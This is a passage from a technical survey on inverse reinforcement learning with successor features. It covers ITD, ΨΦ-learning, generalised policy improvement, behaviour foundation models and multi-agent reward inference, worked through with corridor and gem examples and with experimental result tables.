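The function $F$ can be anything, because adding the same number to every action's score in a state doesn't change the softmax. Subtracting the discounted score of the next step then gives

$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}w=\tfrac{1}{\nu}r(s,a)+F(s)-\gamma F(s').$$

The proof sets the inverse temporal difference loss to zero. A softmax agent varies its next action, so the loss can't be zero at every step, but the same argument works for the average over next actions.

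As an example of shaping, suppose the always-right agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the water, with $\nu=1$, and $F$ is 0.5 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. The recovered reward is then $-0.45$ for the step from cell 3 to cell 4 and 1.5 for the step to the water. From cell 3, walking right is worth $-0.45+0.9\times1.5=0.9$, as before, and stepping left first is still worth 0.729. The agent now seems to dislike entering cell 4 and to like water 50% more, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

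More recordings of the same behaviour would not remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies agents that trade reward against keeping their choices varied. It proves that for any value function, there is a reward that produces both that value function and the observed policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies a further ambiguity for softmax agents. If an action can lead to several next states, reward can move between those states as long as the expected reward stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on shaping from small grids to general state and action spaces. Zhang and colleagues accept the limitation and aim only for rewards that are *compatible* with the observed behaviour.

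Shaping does no harm if the observer only wants to predict the next action in a familiar environment. But it changes the successor features, because a shaped reward adds $F(s)$ to the long-run sum. In the example, the water entry for stepping right from cell 4 is 1.5, although the agent drinks only once. The observer can still compare two actions in the same cell, but can't tell how much water the agent will find or compare forecasts between cells. ToMnet's successor representations don't have this problem, since they come from counting visits to known places.

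### What the ego agent's own rewards add

An ego agent does know one set of rewards, its own. *ΨΦ-learning* adds a third loss that uses them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}=\mathbb{E}\left\|\phi(s,a)^{\top}w^{\text{ego}}-r^{\text{ego}}\right\|.$$

The features that explain the other agents now also have to reproduce the ego agent's rewards. If the ego agent likes water and has found that entering cell 4 carries no penalty, a water feature that includes the $-0.45$ will not fit its experience. The loss does not constrain features irrelevant to the ego agent's task in this way. An ego agent that has pursued many goals should therefore be better at interpreting others than one that has always pursued the same goal. The ego agent can also use the other agents' successor features to choose its own actions, by a rule called generalised policy improvement.

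### Inferring rewards

Filos and colleagues tested the inferred rewards by training a new agent on them and measuring how much true reward it earned. A score of 1 means it earned as much as the same kind of agent trained on the true rewards. They used this test because shaping would make it unfair to compare the inferred and true rewards number by number.

They used three environments. *Roundabout* is a traffic simulation in which drivers leave by different exits. *CoinGrid* is a 7×7 gridworld with coins of three colours. In *FruitBot*, a video game that the agent sees as raw pixels, it collects or avoids fruit and other objects. ITD competed with behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions directly, and with SQIL, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The third competitor, GAIL, trains an imitator against a network that tries to tell its behaviour from the expert's.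 The table gives means and standard errors over three runs:

| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
| GAIL | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| ITD | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |

ITD has a clear advantage only in Roundabout. Its lead over GAIL in CoinGrid is small given that there were only three runs, and in FruitBot every method earned little more than a third of what was possible. Still, ITD does about as well as cloning and SQIL or better, and it also produces an explicit reward for each agent, whereas they produce only a policy.

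In CoinGrid, the learned features were also easy to interpret. One was most active at red coins, another at green coins and a third at yellow coins, although the recordings didn't label the coins as goals. The researchers tried different numbers of features and chose four for CoinGrid, eight for the highway simulation and 64 for FruitBot. Performance dropped with too few features because they couldn't express all the ways the agents' rewards differed.

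### Predicting actions

Filos and colleagues also tested how well ΨΦ-learning predicted what other drivers in Roundabout would do, training it on 80% of the recordings and testing it on the rest. Behavioural cloning did well on the training data but reached little over 80% accuracy on the held-out recordings, and ITD alone did about the same. When the ego agent also learned from its own driving and was given a new task at intervals, accuracy rose to about 95%.

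This fits the idea that pursuing several goals of one's own helps in understanding others, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The cloning network wasn't trained on the ego agent's driving experience. In ΨΦ-learning, all parts of the network share the early layers that process the traffic scene, and these layers train on both the ego agent's experience and the other agents' recorded behaviour. The improvement could therefore come from better perception of the traffic and have little to do with the shared features $\phi$. A cloning network with the same early layers and the same extra experience would have been a more informative comparison.

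The held-out recordings came from the same drivers as the training data, so the 95% applies to new situations but not to new people. Filos and colleagues showed that the products $\psi^{\top}w$ rank the next actions well. They did not score the successor features themselves as forecasts, so it remains open how well each $\psi^k$ predicts what agent $k$ will encounter later.

### What the method assumes

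ITD needs each recording to be labelled with the agent that produced it. If it treated a food-seeker and a water-seeker in the corridor as one agent, it would infer an agent that likes both equally and picks a direction at random in cell 3. The published comparison marks the competing methods as having had privileged information about each recording's task. But when each agent has a single goal, ITD's agent labels provide nearly as much information.

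ITD also requires data on states and actions. In the simulations, the ego car receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and a label for each driver's action, chosen from six or nine options. A real car would have to infer these actions from how the other vehicles move. The model assumes that the observed agent's choices depend on the same state that the observer sees. It therefore cannot represent false beliefs and, like Borsa and colleagues' codes, attributes the wrong preferences to an agent that is mistaken about where things are.

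The softmax allows for random mistakes, and one of the three demonstrators in FruitBot did act at random. Systematic mistakes are harder to handle, because ITD treats any regular pattern of behaviour as a preference. If a driver always brakes too late, ITD will infer a reward for braking late. That reward can still predict the driver's next actions in familiar traffic, but it may fail badly when conditions change.

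Actions that the agent never takes reintroduce part of the off-policy problem. If an agent always goes right, the recordings contain no step left, so the inverse temporal difference loss has no term for that step. The cloning loss keeps falling as the score for left gets lower, so the final estimate depends on when training stops. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls errors in estimating state-action pairs missing from the data *extrapolation error*, and found that learners trained on a fixed set of data could do much worse than the agent that produced it. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that inferred rewards for states outside the recordings depend largely on the design of the network.

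Each agent has its own $\psi^k$, so the model grows in proportion to the number of agents. Filos and colleagues suggest replacing these separate networks with a universal one like Borsa and colleagues'. Unlike ToMnet, ITD has to train new successor features and preferences before it can predict a new agent, though it could keep the shared features and so have less to learn. *Basis for Intentions* (2022) follows a similar idea and uses the learner's past experience to infer another agent's goals more efficiently. Filos and colleagues leave out strategic settings, in which agents reason about each other, but Zhang and colleagues extended ITD to these.

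### Evaluating policies that nobody recorded

An older method does have to solve the off-policy problem. In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) inferred an expert's preferences by comparing the expert with a series of candidate policies. The method estimates the first candidate's successor features, then looks for preferences under which the expert's successor features score better than those of every candidate so far. The best policy for these preferences becomes the next candidate.

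The candidates have never acted, so the only data are the expert's recordings. The target for a candidate $\pi$ after a recorded step is

$$\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\psi^{\pi}(s',a').$$

This averages over what the candidate would do next and ignores what the expert did. It needs no importance weights, because the learner knows the candidate's policy. But if the candidate prefers actions that the expert never took, the sum relies on estimates that the recordings cannot correct. Lee and colleagues therefore started from a network trained to imitate the expert, so that the candidates stayed close to the recorded behaviour. The network also learned to predict the next state, and its inner layers supplied the features.

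They applied the method to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using intensive-care records of 17,898 patients. The state consisted of 46 measurements, and the action was one of five dose levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. For new patients, the dose the method selected matched the clinicians' choice 79% of the time, compared with 39% and 36% for two earlier methods. The method did not converge without the pretrained starting policy.

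The imitation network on its own matched 80%, so the inferred preferences did not improve the predictions, but they do help explain the prescriptions. The recovered reward favoured a high dose for patients with low blood pressure, a fast heart rate or few platelets, which clinical experts considered sensible. Shaping makes the reward harder to interpret, since other rewards could explain the same prescriptions. The method also treats all clinicians as a single expert, whereas ITD could have given each clinician separate preferences if the records had identified who wrote each prescription.

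### Matching successor features without seeing actions

Many recordings, such as videos, don't include the actions. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses features that depend only on states, so a learner can imitate an expert without knowing which actions took the expert from one state to the next.

The learner adds up the discounted features along the expert's recorded path to get $\hat\psi^{E}$, and estimates its own successor features $\hat\psi^{\pi}$ by temporal differences. It then uses the difference as preferences,

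$$w\propto\hat\psi^{E}-\hat\psi^{\pi},$$

and changes its policy to earn more of the resulting reward. If the expert in the corridor always goes right and the learner tosses a coin, the difference in cell 3 is $(0,0.9)-(0.38,0.38)=(-0.38,0.52)$. The learner gets a reward for water and a penalty for food, so it starts going right more often. As its successor features approach the expert's, the difference shrinks to zero.

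Jain and colleagues tested this on ten simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged or four-legged body walk and run, using one expert recording per task. Averaged over the tasks, their method scored 16% higher than its competitors, including two that, unlike it, had access to the expert's actions. It also learned the features during training, and those trained to predict the next state worked best.

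This method requires the learner to practise in the environment, which ITD does not, and in these experiments it practised for a million steps per task. The learner must also be able to do what the expert does, which an observer of other drivers or animals often can't. The vector $w$ doesn't describe the expert's preferences, since it depends on the learner's current policy and becomes zero once the learner matches the expert. An observer could predict the expert by running the trained imitator, but agents with the same successor features can still behave differently, because successor features leave out order and timing.

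## Using other agents' successor features to choose one's own actions

An ego agent whose preferences differ from those of everyone it has observed should not imitate any of them all the way. It can still use their successor features to work out, in each state, whom it would pay to copy from there on. *Generalised policy improvement* (GPI), which Barreto and colleagues introduced together with successor features, turns this into a rule for choosing actions. Given policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and the ego agent's preferences $w$,

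$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}w.$$

In each state, the ego agent scores every action under every policy and takes the action with the highest score, so it can copy different agents at different times.

Suppose the ego agent in the corridor values food at 1 and water at 0.5, and has observed one agent that always goes left and another that always goes right. Its scores in cell 3 are:

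| Policy after the first step | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Always right | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Highest score | 0.9 | 0.729 |

The agent goes left. The left-going policy also gives the best score for stepping right, because an agent that steps right and then turns around still reaches the food.

### Why the result is never worse

Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the highest score of action $a$ under any policy in the set. Suppose the ego agent takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$. One of the old policies, $\pi_i$, would now take the action $\pi_i(s')$. The ego agent takes the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$, which is worth at least as much. On average over the possible next states, therefore,

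$$r+\gamma\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\;\geq\; r+\gamma\,Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))=Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

Choosing one action by GPI and then following the best old policy is at least as good as following any single old policy throughout. The same argument applies to each later choice, and discounting makes the rewards after a long series of choices negligible.

The ego agent can also do better than every policy in the set. Suppose the food no longer ends the walk and the agent can take each item once. From cell 3, the left-going agent eats and then stays at the wall, which is worth 0.9 to the ego agent, while the right-going agent only drinks, which is worth 0.45. The ego agent copies the left-going agent until it has eaten, then copies the right-going agent, and earns $0.9+0.5\times0.9^5\approx1.20$.

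The guarantee weakens when the forecasts are inexact. If every score is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, the ego agent can fall short of the best old policy by up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\epsilon$ in the corridor.

Barreto and colleagues tested GPI on an agent's own old policies in a four-room maze. A new task began every 20,000 steps, when the rewards for three classes of object changed. Over 250 tasks, the agent's average return was more than twice that of an agent that picked an old policy to reuse at the start of each episode.

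### Other agents' forecasts and one's own

ΨΦ-learning adds other agents' policies to the set. Filos and colleagues take the successor features $\psi^1,\dots,\psi^K$ that ITD recovers from recordings and put them into one maximisation with the ego agent's own:

$$\pi^{\text{ego}}(s)=\arg\max_a\,\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K,\,\text{ego}\}}\psi^{k}(s,a)^{\top}w^{\text{ego}}.$$

The ego agent finds $w^{\text{ego}}$ by fitting the shared features to the rewards it has received, and learns $\psi^{\text{ego}}$ from its own experience. Early on, forecasts of the other agents' behavior can guide it to places it has never reached. As its own policy improves, $\psi^{\text{ego}}$ should give the highest value in the comparison more often.

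ITD recovers rewards only up to shaping, but agents' forecasts can still be compared if the estimates fit well. Because all agents share the same features, shaping then shifts their forecasts in a given state by the same amount. In the earlier example, every agent's water forecast in cell 4 is 0.5 too high, so the ranking stays the same.

Random errors are more troublesome, because taking a maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. Suppose four policies give an action the same true score, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The highest of the four is too high 94% of the time. Filos and colleagues therefore train two networks for each agent's successor features and use the lower of the two estimates. If the two networks' errors were independent, the highest score would then be too high 68% of the time.

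### How much the ego agent can lose

Theorem 2 of Filos and colleagues compares the GPI policy with the best possible policy for the ego agent's preferences $w'$:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\leq\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\phi_{\max}\min_j\|w'-w_j\|+2\delta_r+\|w'\|\,\delta_{\Psi}+\frac{\delta_r}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The first term in the bracket is the distance between the ego agent's preferences and those of the most similar observed agent, multiplied by the length of the longest feature vector. $\delta_r$ is the largest error in approximating any agent's true reward with a weighted sum of the learned features, and $\delta_{\Psi}$ bounds the error in the successor features. The terms with $\delta_r$ extend Barreto and colleagues' guarantee, which assumed that the features can describe every reward exactly.

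The bound is too loose to be useful numerically. In the corridor, the nearest observed agent has preferences $(1,0)$, at a distance of 0.5, so the bound allows a loss of 10 even with perfect estimates. No walk is worth more than 1, and the actual loss is 0. Errors in the features loosen the bound even more, because it multiplies $\delta_r$ by 240 at $\gamma=0.9$ and by about two million at $\gamma=0.999$, the discount in the FruitBot experiments. The Highway experiments used $\gamma=1$, where the bound is infinite.

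The theorem also assumes that each observed agent acts optimally, while ITD assumes a softmax policy. Distance between preference vectors is also a crude measure of how much two agents' preferences differ. An agent with preferences $(10,0)$ wants exactly what one with $(1,0)$ wants, but the first is 9 away from the ego agent and the second is 0.5 away.

### Driving and collecting fruit

Filos and colleagues tested ΨΦ-learning in the *Highway* simulation, where the ego car observes the five nearest cars. They compared it with cloning, SQIL and DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network and ignores what the other drivers do. They also compared it with a version of DQN that had the additional task of predicting the other drivers' actions.

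When the other drivers had the same goal as the ego car, cloning and SQIL learned fastest. ΨΦ-learning was competitive with them and did better than DQN with the additional task. Plain DQN learned slowly. In a second version, the other cars stood still while the ego car had to accelerate and reach a particular lane. Cloning and SQIL did badly, but ΨΦ-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. In the third and most realistic version, the drivers differed in their preferred speed, lane and following distance, and ΨΦ-learning clearly did best.

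In *FruitBot*, the ego agent had to collect fruit and avoid other objects. It watched three agents playing in parallel: one collected everything, one collected the other objects and avoided fruit, and one acted at random. None of them was doing the ego agent's task, yet ΨΦ-learning did better than cloning, SQIL and two versions of PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

These results are learning curves from three runs per condition, enough to show large differences but not small ones. The researchers tuned the settings on DQN and reused them for ΨΦ-learning, so the tuning probably didn't favour their method. However, they report no version of ΨΦ-learning without GPI, so some of the advantage may come from the shared features and network layers, which are trained on the other agents' recordings whether or not the ego agent copies those agents.

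### New goals in CoinGrid

The CoinGrid experiment tests transfer more directly. The ego agent had recordings of agents collecting red or green coins, and then faced new combinations of rewards and penalties for the two colours. The table gives its average score after 0, 1 and 100 episodes of practice on the new task, where 1.0 is the maximum:

| New task | SQIL: 0 | 1 | 100 | ΨΦ-learning: 0 | 1 | 100 |
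|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collect red, avoid green | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoid red, collect green | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoid both | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

ΨΦ-learning needs only one episode because it has just four preferences to estimate. The small gains with no practice may come from updating these preferences at every step, which would let the agent learn from the first coin it picks up.

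GPI can also use the successor features of agents that collect coins to avoid coins, as the corridor shows. Suppose the ego agent has preferences $(-1,-1)$. In cell 4, stepping right scores −1 under either observed policy, and stepping left scores −0.81 because a later penalty counts for less. The ego agent therefore turns back, and it turns back in cell 2 for the same reason. It stays in the middle forever and never incurs a penalty, although neither observed agent would have stayed there.

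### When copying misleads

The observed agents may all want something irrelevant to the ego agent's goal. Suppose they all go to the shade in cell 4 and stay there, while the ego agent wants only food. In cell 3, their forecasts of food are 0 for both actions, so the ego agent has to rely on its own forecasts. Considering theirs does it no harm if all the forecasts are exact. The stationary cars in Highway were an example of this.

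An agent that tosses a coin at every step is more helpful, even though it has no preferences. As in the earlier example of a change in taste, its forecasts of food are highest for a step left from cell 3, so the ego agent goes straight to the food when it uses them. Another agent is helpful if its behaviour leads to the things the ego agent values, and similar preferences are only one reason why it might.

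A more serious problem arises when an observed agent can do something the ego agent cannot. For example, suppose only the left-going agent can open a door between cells 2 and 1. The ego agent follows that agent's forecast to cell 2, where pushing left scores 1 and every alternative scores less. It pushes against the door forever and earns nothing, although going right from cell 3 would have earned 0.45. Its own successor features may correctly show that pushing is useless, but this doesn't change its choice because the maximum selects the other agent's higher forecast.

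*Robust Successor Features* extends the guarantee for GPI to policies learned under different transition probabilities, with additional loss terms that disappear when the transitions match. The method scores the first step with the ego agent's own transitions, but when it uses a forecast learned under other transitions, the later steps still follow those transitions. The ego agent would therefore still be stuck at the door. Pushing keeps it in cell 2, where the forecast still predicts food on the next step, so pushing scores 0.9 and turning round scores 0.81.

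The network in this method can also take a description of the transitions and produce forecasts for the ego agent's own abilities. On unseen combinations of rewards and transitions in a gridworld, it reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. To get past the door, the ego agent would have to compare only these forecasts, without the ones borrowed from other agents.

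ITD's unreliable estimates for actions missing from the recordings can also make GPI choose the wrong action. If the network puts the left-going agent's food forecast for a step right from cell 3 at 1.2 instead of 0.729, the ego agent steps right. In cell 4 it turns back for the food, but in cell 3 it steps right again, so this one error keeps it from ever reaching the food.

The two pessimistic networks offer limited protection against overestimates, since both extrapolate from the same recordings and can be wrong in the same direction. Barreto and colleagues noticed the danger of overestimates and used the agent's new experience to keep updating whichever forecast had determined its action. ΨΦ-learning trains the other agents' successor features only on recordings of those agents, so they aren't directly corrected when the ego agent does worse than they predicted. ΨΦ-learning could apply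 the same remedy by using ITD's estimate of the other agent's policy, but the correction would only be as accurate as that estimate.

### Policy codes from a few demonstrations

ITD has to train a new $\psi$ for every agent. A *behaviour foundation model* does most of its learning before it encounters the agent, using a large set of exploratory movements without rewards or demonstrations. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, used the *forward-backward* version, which covers a whole family of policies $\pi_z$ with two networks:

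$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s'),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z.$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how often state $s'$ occurs in the training data. The vector $B(s')$ describes state $s'$, and $F(s,a,z)$ gives the successor features of policy $\pi_z$ for a rescaled version of $B$. Once an observer has a code $z$ for an agent, it can get the agent's successor features from $F$ without further training.

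The researchers tried several ways of finding the code. The fastest is to average $B$ over the recorded states, which takes less than five seconds and doesn't require the recorded actions. Another is to search for the code whose successor features match the discounted features along the recorded path. A third is to search for the code that makes the recorded actions most likely.

On 21 simulated tasks, with one recording per task, the averaging method earned about 69% of the expert's return. The best conventional method tested earned 70% but needed seven hours of training. Cloning from scratch earned 31%, while cloning restricted to the model's own policies earned 68%. Knowing in advance which behaviours make sense in an environment evidently makes up for a lack of recordings.

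The weakness of averaging is that it amounts to rewarding every state the expert visited. Suppose an expert walks from cell 3 to the water, and the training data cover all cells equally. Cells 4 and 5 then get equal rewards. An optimal agent will step back and forth between cells 3 and 4 to keep collecting the reward on cell 4, instead of ending the walk at the water. This does little harm in tasks such as standing or running, where the expert keeps doing the same thing. Matching successor features avoids the problem, because the pacing agent's successor features are quite different from the expert's.

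Like Borsa and colleagues' codes, these codes can represent only policies that are optimal for some weighting of the features. The models in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) share this restriction. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the policy retrieved for a known reward is optimal if that reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. An expert who switches between goals has no single code. Pirotta and colleagues could imitate a sequence of yoga poses only by giving the model a new code at every step, aimed at a state slightly further along the recording. This reproduces the recording but can't predict what the expert will do after it ends.

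*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) found that the plain forward-backward method performs poorly when it learns from a few near-optimal examples of specific tasks. An observer of other drivers often has this kind of data.

Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, examined what happens when the imitator has to act in changed conditions, such as heavier limbs or stiffer joints. They inferred each code from four recordings made under the original conditions. Instead of looking for the code that best fits these recordings, they looked for the one with the smallest error in the worst case within a set of possible changes:

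$$\min_z\,\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_T}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\pi_z(\cdot\mid s),\pi_D(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the expert's policy, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two policies' actions differ, and $\rho_T$ describes which states the expert would visit under the transitions $T$. Across 12 tasks with walking and running bodies, the ordinary codes generally lost the most return as conditions changed, and the robust codes lost less. Finding an ordinary code took one minute, and finding a robust one took five or ten, depending on the version. Robust methods that train on each task separately took over five hours.

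The demonstrations in this experiment came from a behaviour foundation model, so such a model can represent these experts, but it may not be able to represent human drivers. Both studies also measured the imitator's return, which shows that it achieves roughly what the expert achieves. A high return doesn't establish that the code predicts the expert's next movement, because two bodies can run equally fast with different gaits.

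### Copying a driver and responding to one

GPI does not account for the other agent's presence, and neither did the copying score when two agents wanted the same water. To respond to another agent, the ego agent has to calculate what it would gain from its own action given what the other agent is about to do.

If a neighbouring car always merges into the first gap on its left, that habit may be worth copying. But if both cars are approaching the same gap, the habit is a reason for the ego car to stay out. The neighbour's successor features may predict the merge, but GPI doesn't use them to anticipate what the neighbour will do.

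The ego car in Highway had to avoid other cars. Its state included their positions and speeds, so it could learn from its own driving which manoeuvres tend to end in a collision. It did not use other drivers' successor features to predict where they would be. Several agents can apply GPI at once, but two cars may pick the same gap unless their forecasts account for each other's choices.

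## When other agents anticipate, react or change

A new wall can make stored forecasts wrong, and so can another agent that changes its policy. Suppose agent A in cell 3 always goes right, and agent B stands in cell 4. There is enough water for both, B leaves the corridor once it has drunk, and two agents who bump into each other stay where they are. If B goes right at once, A follows and drinks on its second step, so A's water forecast is 0.9. If B instead pushes left with probability $q$ at each step, A's forecast $x$ for a step right satisfies

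$$x=(1-q)\times 0.9+q\times 0.9x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{0.9(1-q)}{1-0.9q}.$$

The forecast is 0.82 for $q=0.5$, 0.47 for $q=0.9$ and 0 for $q=1$, although A's policy and the corridor are the same in every case.

The definition of $\psi$ hides this dependence in the transition probabilities. For agent $i$, the chance of reaching state $s'$ is

$$T_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

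where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. A forecast learned with these transitions holds only as long as the others keep their policies.

A can still forecast what other agents will do if they merely react. If B always steps aside when someone approaches, its behaviour depends on A, but the rule is fixed, so A can learn its consequences as it would those of an automatic door. The forecast fails when the rule itself changes, which researchers call *non-stationarity*. This can happen because agents adjust to what they expect of each other, because several switch policies at once, or because they learn during the interaction.

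### Averaging over what others may do

When agents move simultaneously, each has to choose before it sees what the others do. Zhang and colleagues start from successor features for joint actions, $\Psi_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$, which forecast what agent $i$ will encounter if everyone takes the given actions now. Agent $i$ doesn't know $a_{-i}$, but it has a belief $\mu_i(a_{-i}\mid s)$ about it. Averaging over this belief gives the *belief-conditioned successor features* of the agent's own action:

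$$\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\mu_i(a_{-i}\mid s)\,\Psi_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The belief also covers later steps, since $\Psi_i$ is computed as if the others will keep acting as agent $i$ expects. If A expects B to push left half the time, A's water forecast for a step right is 0.82, regardless of how B actually behaves.

The preference vector $w_i$ is the same in every term of the average, so the value of an action is again a product, $\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)^{\top}w_i$. The agent then chooses by the same softmax, or *logit*, rule as in single-agent ITD, except that the rule multiplies each value by a number $\lambda_i$, which describes how consistently the agent takes the better option.

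### Taste or mistrust

Suppose two agents can each go to a private gem, which gives a reward of 1, or to a joint gem, which gives each agent a reward of 6 if both come and nothing if only one does. All the gems are one step away. With the features (private gem, joint gem), an agent's belief-conditioned successor features are $(1,0)$ for going to the private gem and $(0,p)$ for going to the joint gem, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to its partner coming. With preferences $(1,6)$, the values are 1 and $6p$, so the joint gem is the better choice if $p$ is above $1/6$.

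The agent's choice depends only on the product of $p$ and the joint gem's value, so an agent that takes the private gem may care little for the joint gem or may not trust its partner to come. If the joint gem is worth 6 to the agent and the agent puts $p$ at 0.1, the product is 0.6. An observer that wrongly assumes the agent puts $p$ at 0.9 would explain the same behaviour with a joint gem value of only $0.6/0.9\approx0.67$.

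Theories of strategic behaviour differ in where the belief comes from. *Level-k reasoning* starts with a simple level-0 agent, and each higher-level agent believes the others are one level below it. If a level-0 agent tosses a coin and $\lambda=1$, a level-1 agent goes for the joint gem 88% of the time and a level-2 agent 99% of the time. If a level-0 agent always takes its private gem, the figures are 27% and 65%.

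In a *logit equilibrium*, each agent's belief matches what the others really do. Here this means solving

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(6p-1)}}.$$

For $\lambda=1$ the only solution is about 99%. For $\lambda=5$ there are three: almost 100%, about 9% and about 1%. In the 1% solution, both agents stay away from the joint gem because each correctly expects the other to stay away.

In all these cases, the features and preferences stay the same and only $\mu_i$ differs, so Zhang and colleagues can cover several theories of strategic behaviour with one model of rewards. But even when an agent's belief is correct, an observer can't always tell what the agent wants. Two agents in the 1% equilibrium go for the joint gem on 0.9% of rounds. If the joint gem were worth only 1 to one of them, and its partner behaved as before, that agent would go for it on 0.7% of rounds. An observer would need a very long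 record to notice the difference.

### Learning from recorded interactions

Like single-agent ITD, MA-UITD learns from a fixed set of recordings without reward labels. Its inverse temporal difference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UITD}}=\mathbb{E}\left\|\bar\Psi_i(s_t,a_{i,t})-\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma\,\tilde\Psi_i(s_{t+1},a_{i,t+1})\right\|^2,$$

where the tilde again marks a copy that stays fixed during the update. The other agents' actions don't appear in the formula. They affect the loss through the recorded next state, and since the recordings contain each of their actions as often as they took it, the estimate settles on the average. If the partner came to the joint gem on 90% of the agent's visits, the forecast for going there will be 0.9.

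This makes the method simple, because it needs no separate model of the other agents. But it also assumes that every agent expected the others to do what they actually did. An agent that wrongly distrusts a reliable partner will therefore look like one that doesn't want the joint gem. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs together with rewards to future work.

A second loss fits the agents' choices. If there are only a few possible actions, it is the cloning loss of single-agent ITD. For continuous movements, the sum in the softmax becomes an integral that is too expensive to compute, so MA-UITD compares the score $q^{+}$ of the recorded action with the scores $q_k^{-}$ of $K$ alternatives:

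$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{q^{+}/\tau}}{e^{q^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{k}e^{q_k^{-}/\tau}}\right].$$

The temperature $\tau$ plays the role of $\lambda_i$. The alternatives are movements that the same agent made at other moments in the recordings, but if an agent always moved in the same way, these would be identical to its real choices and the loss would provide no information about what the agent wants.

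The rewards in this method depend only on the state an agent arrives in, which rules out most shaping. In the earlier example, shaping changed the reward for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 to $-0.45$. With the same shaping, an agent already in cell 4 that bumps into something receives $0.5-0.45=0.05$. Both steps end in cell 4, so a reward that depends only on the arrival state would have to be the same for both. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compare inferred and true rewards directly.

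### Results in games and with mice

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in three games. In *Simple Spread*, two agents try to cover two landmarks. In *Simple Push*, a "good" agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. *Gems* has the same payoffs as the example above, with gems at varying distances. One competitor, MA-AIRL, trains its reward estimates against policies that practise in the environment. The other, MAMQL, also averages over what the other agents do, but only works with a limited set of actions. The table gives the average true return of the recovered policies over three training runs (higher is better):

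| Method | Simple Spread | Push, adversary | Push, good agent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the recordings | −21.6 | 0.72 | −7.23 | 3.58 |
| MA-AIRL | −22.1 | −0.04 | −7.89 | 0.52 |
| MAMQL | −28.1 | 0.47 | −7.44 | 2.59 |
| MA-UITD | −21.8 | 0.59 | −7.32 | 2.95 |

MA-UITD came closest to the experts in every column. Its inferred rewards also correlated most strongly with the true rewards, at 0.94 in Simple Spread, 0.71 in Gems, and 0.85 for the good agent and 0.56 for the adversary in Simple Push. MA-AIRL reached 0.64 in Simple Spread and 0.23 in Gems, and MAMQL's correlations were mostly close to zero or negative.

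The Gems recordings contain equal numbers of fully cooperative and fully competitive episodes. At the start of an episode, the partner is therefore about as likely to be heading for the joint gem as not, and an agent that believed this should usually go there too. In competitive episodes, however, the partner never comes, so taking the private gem makes sense. MA-UITD's belief depends only on the current state, so it mixes the two kinds of episode until the agents' positions reveal which kind it is. The inferred rewards may therefore partly reflect the agents' mistrust of their partners. The recovered policies still reproduced the mixture fairly well. Joint gems made up 45% of the gems they collected, compared with 50% in the recordings. MAMQL averaged 51% but varied much more between runs, and MA-AIRL never collected the joint gem.

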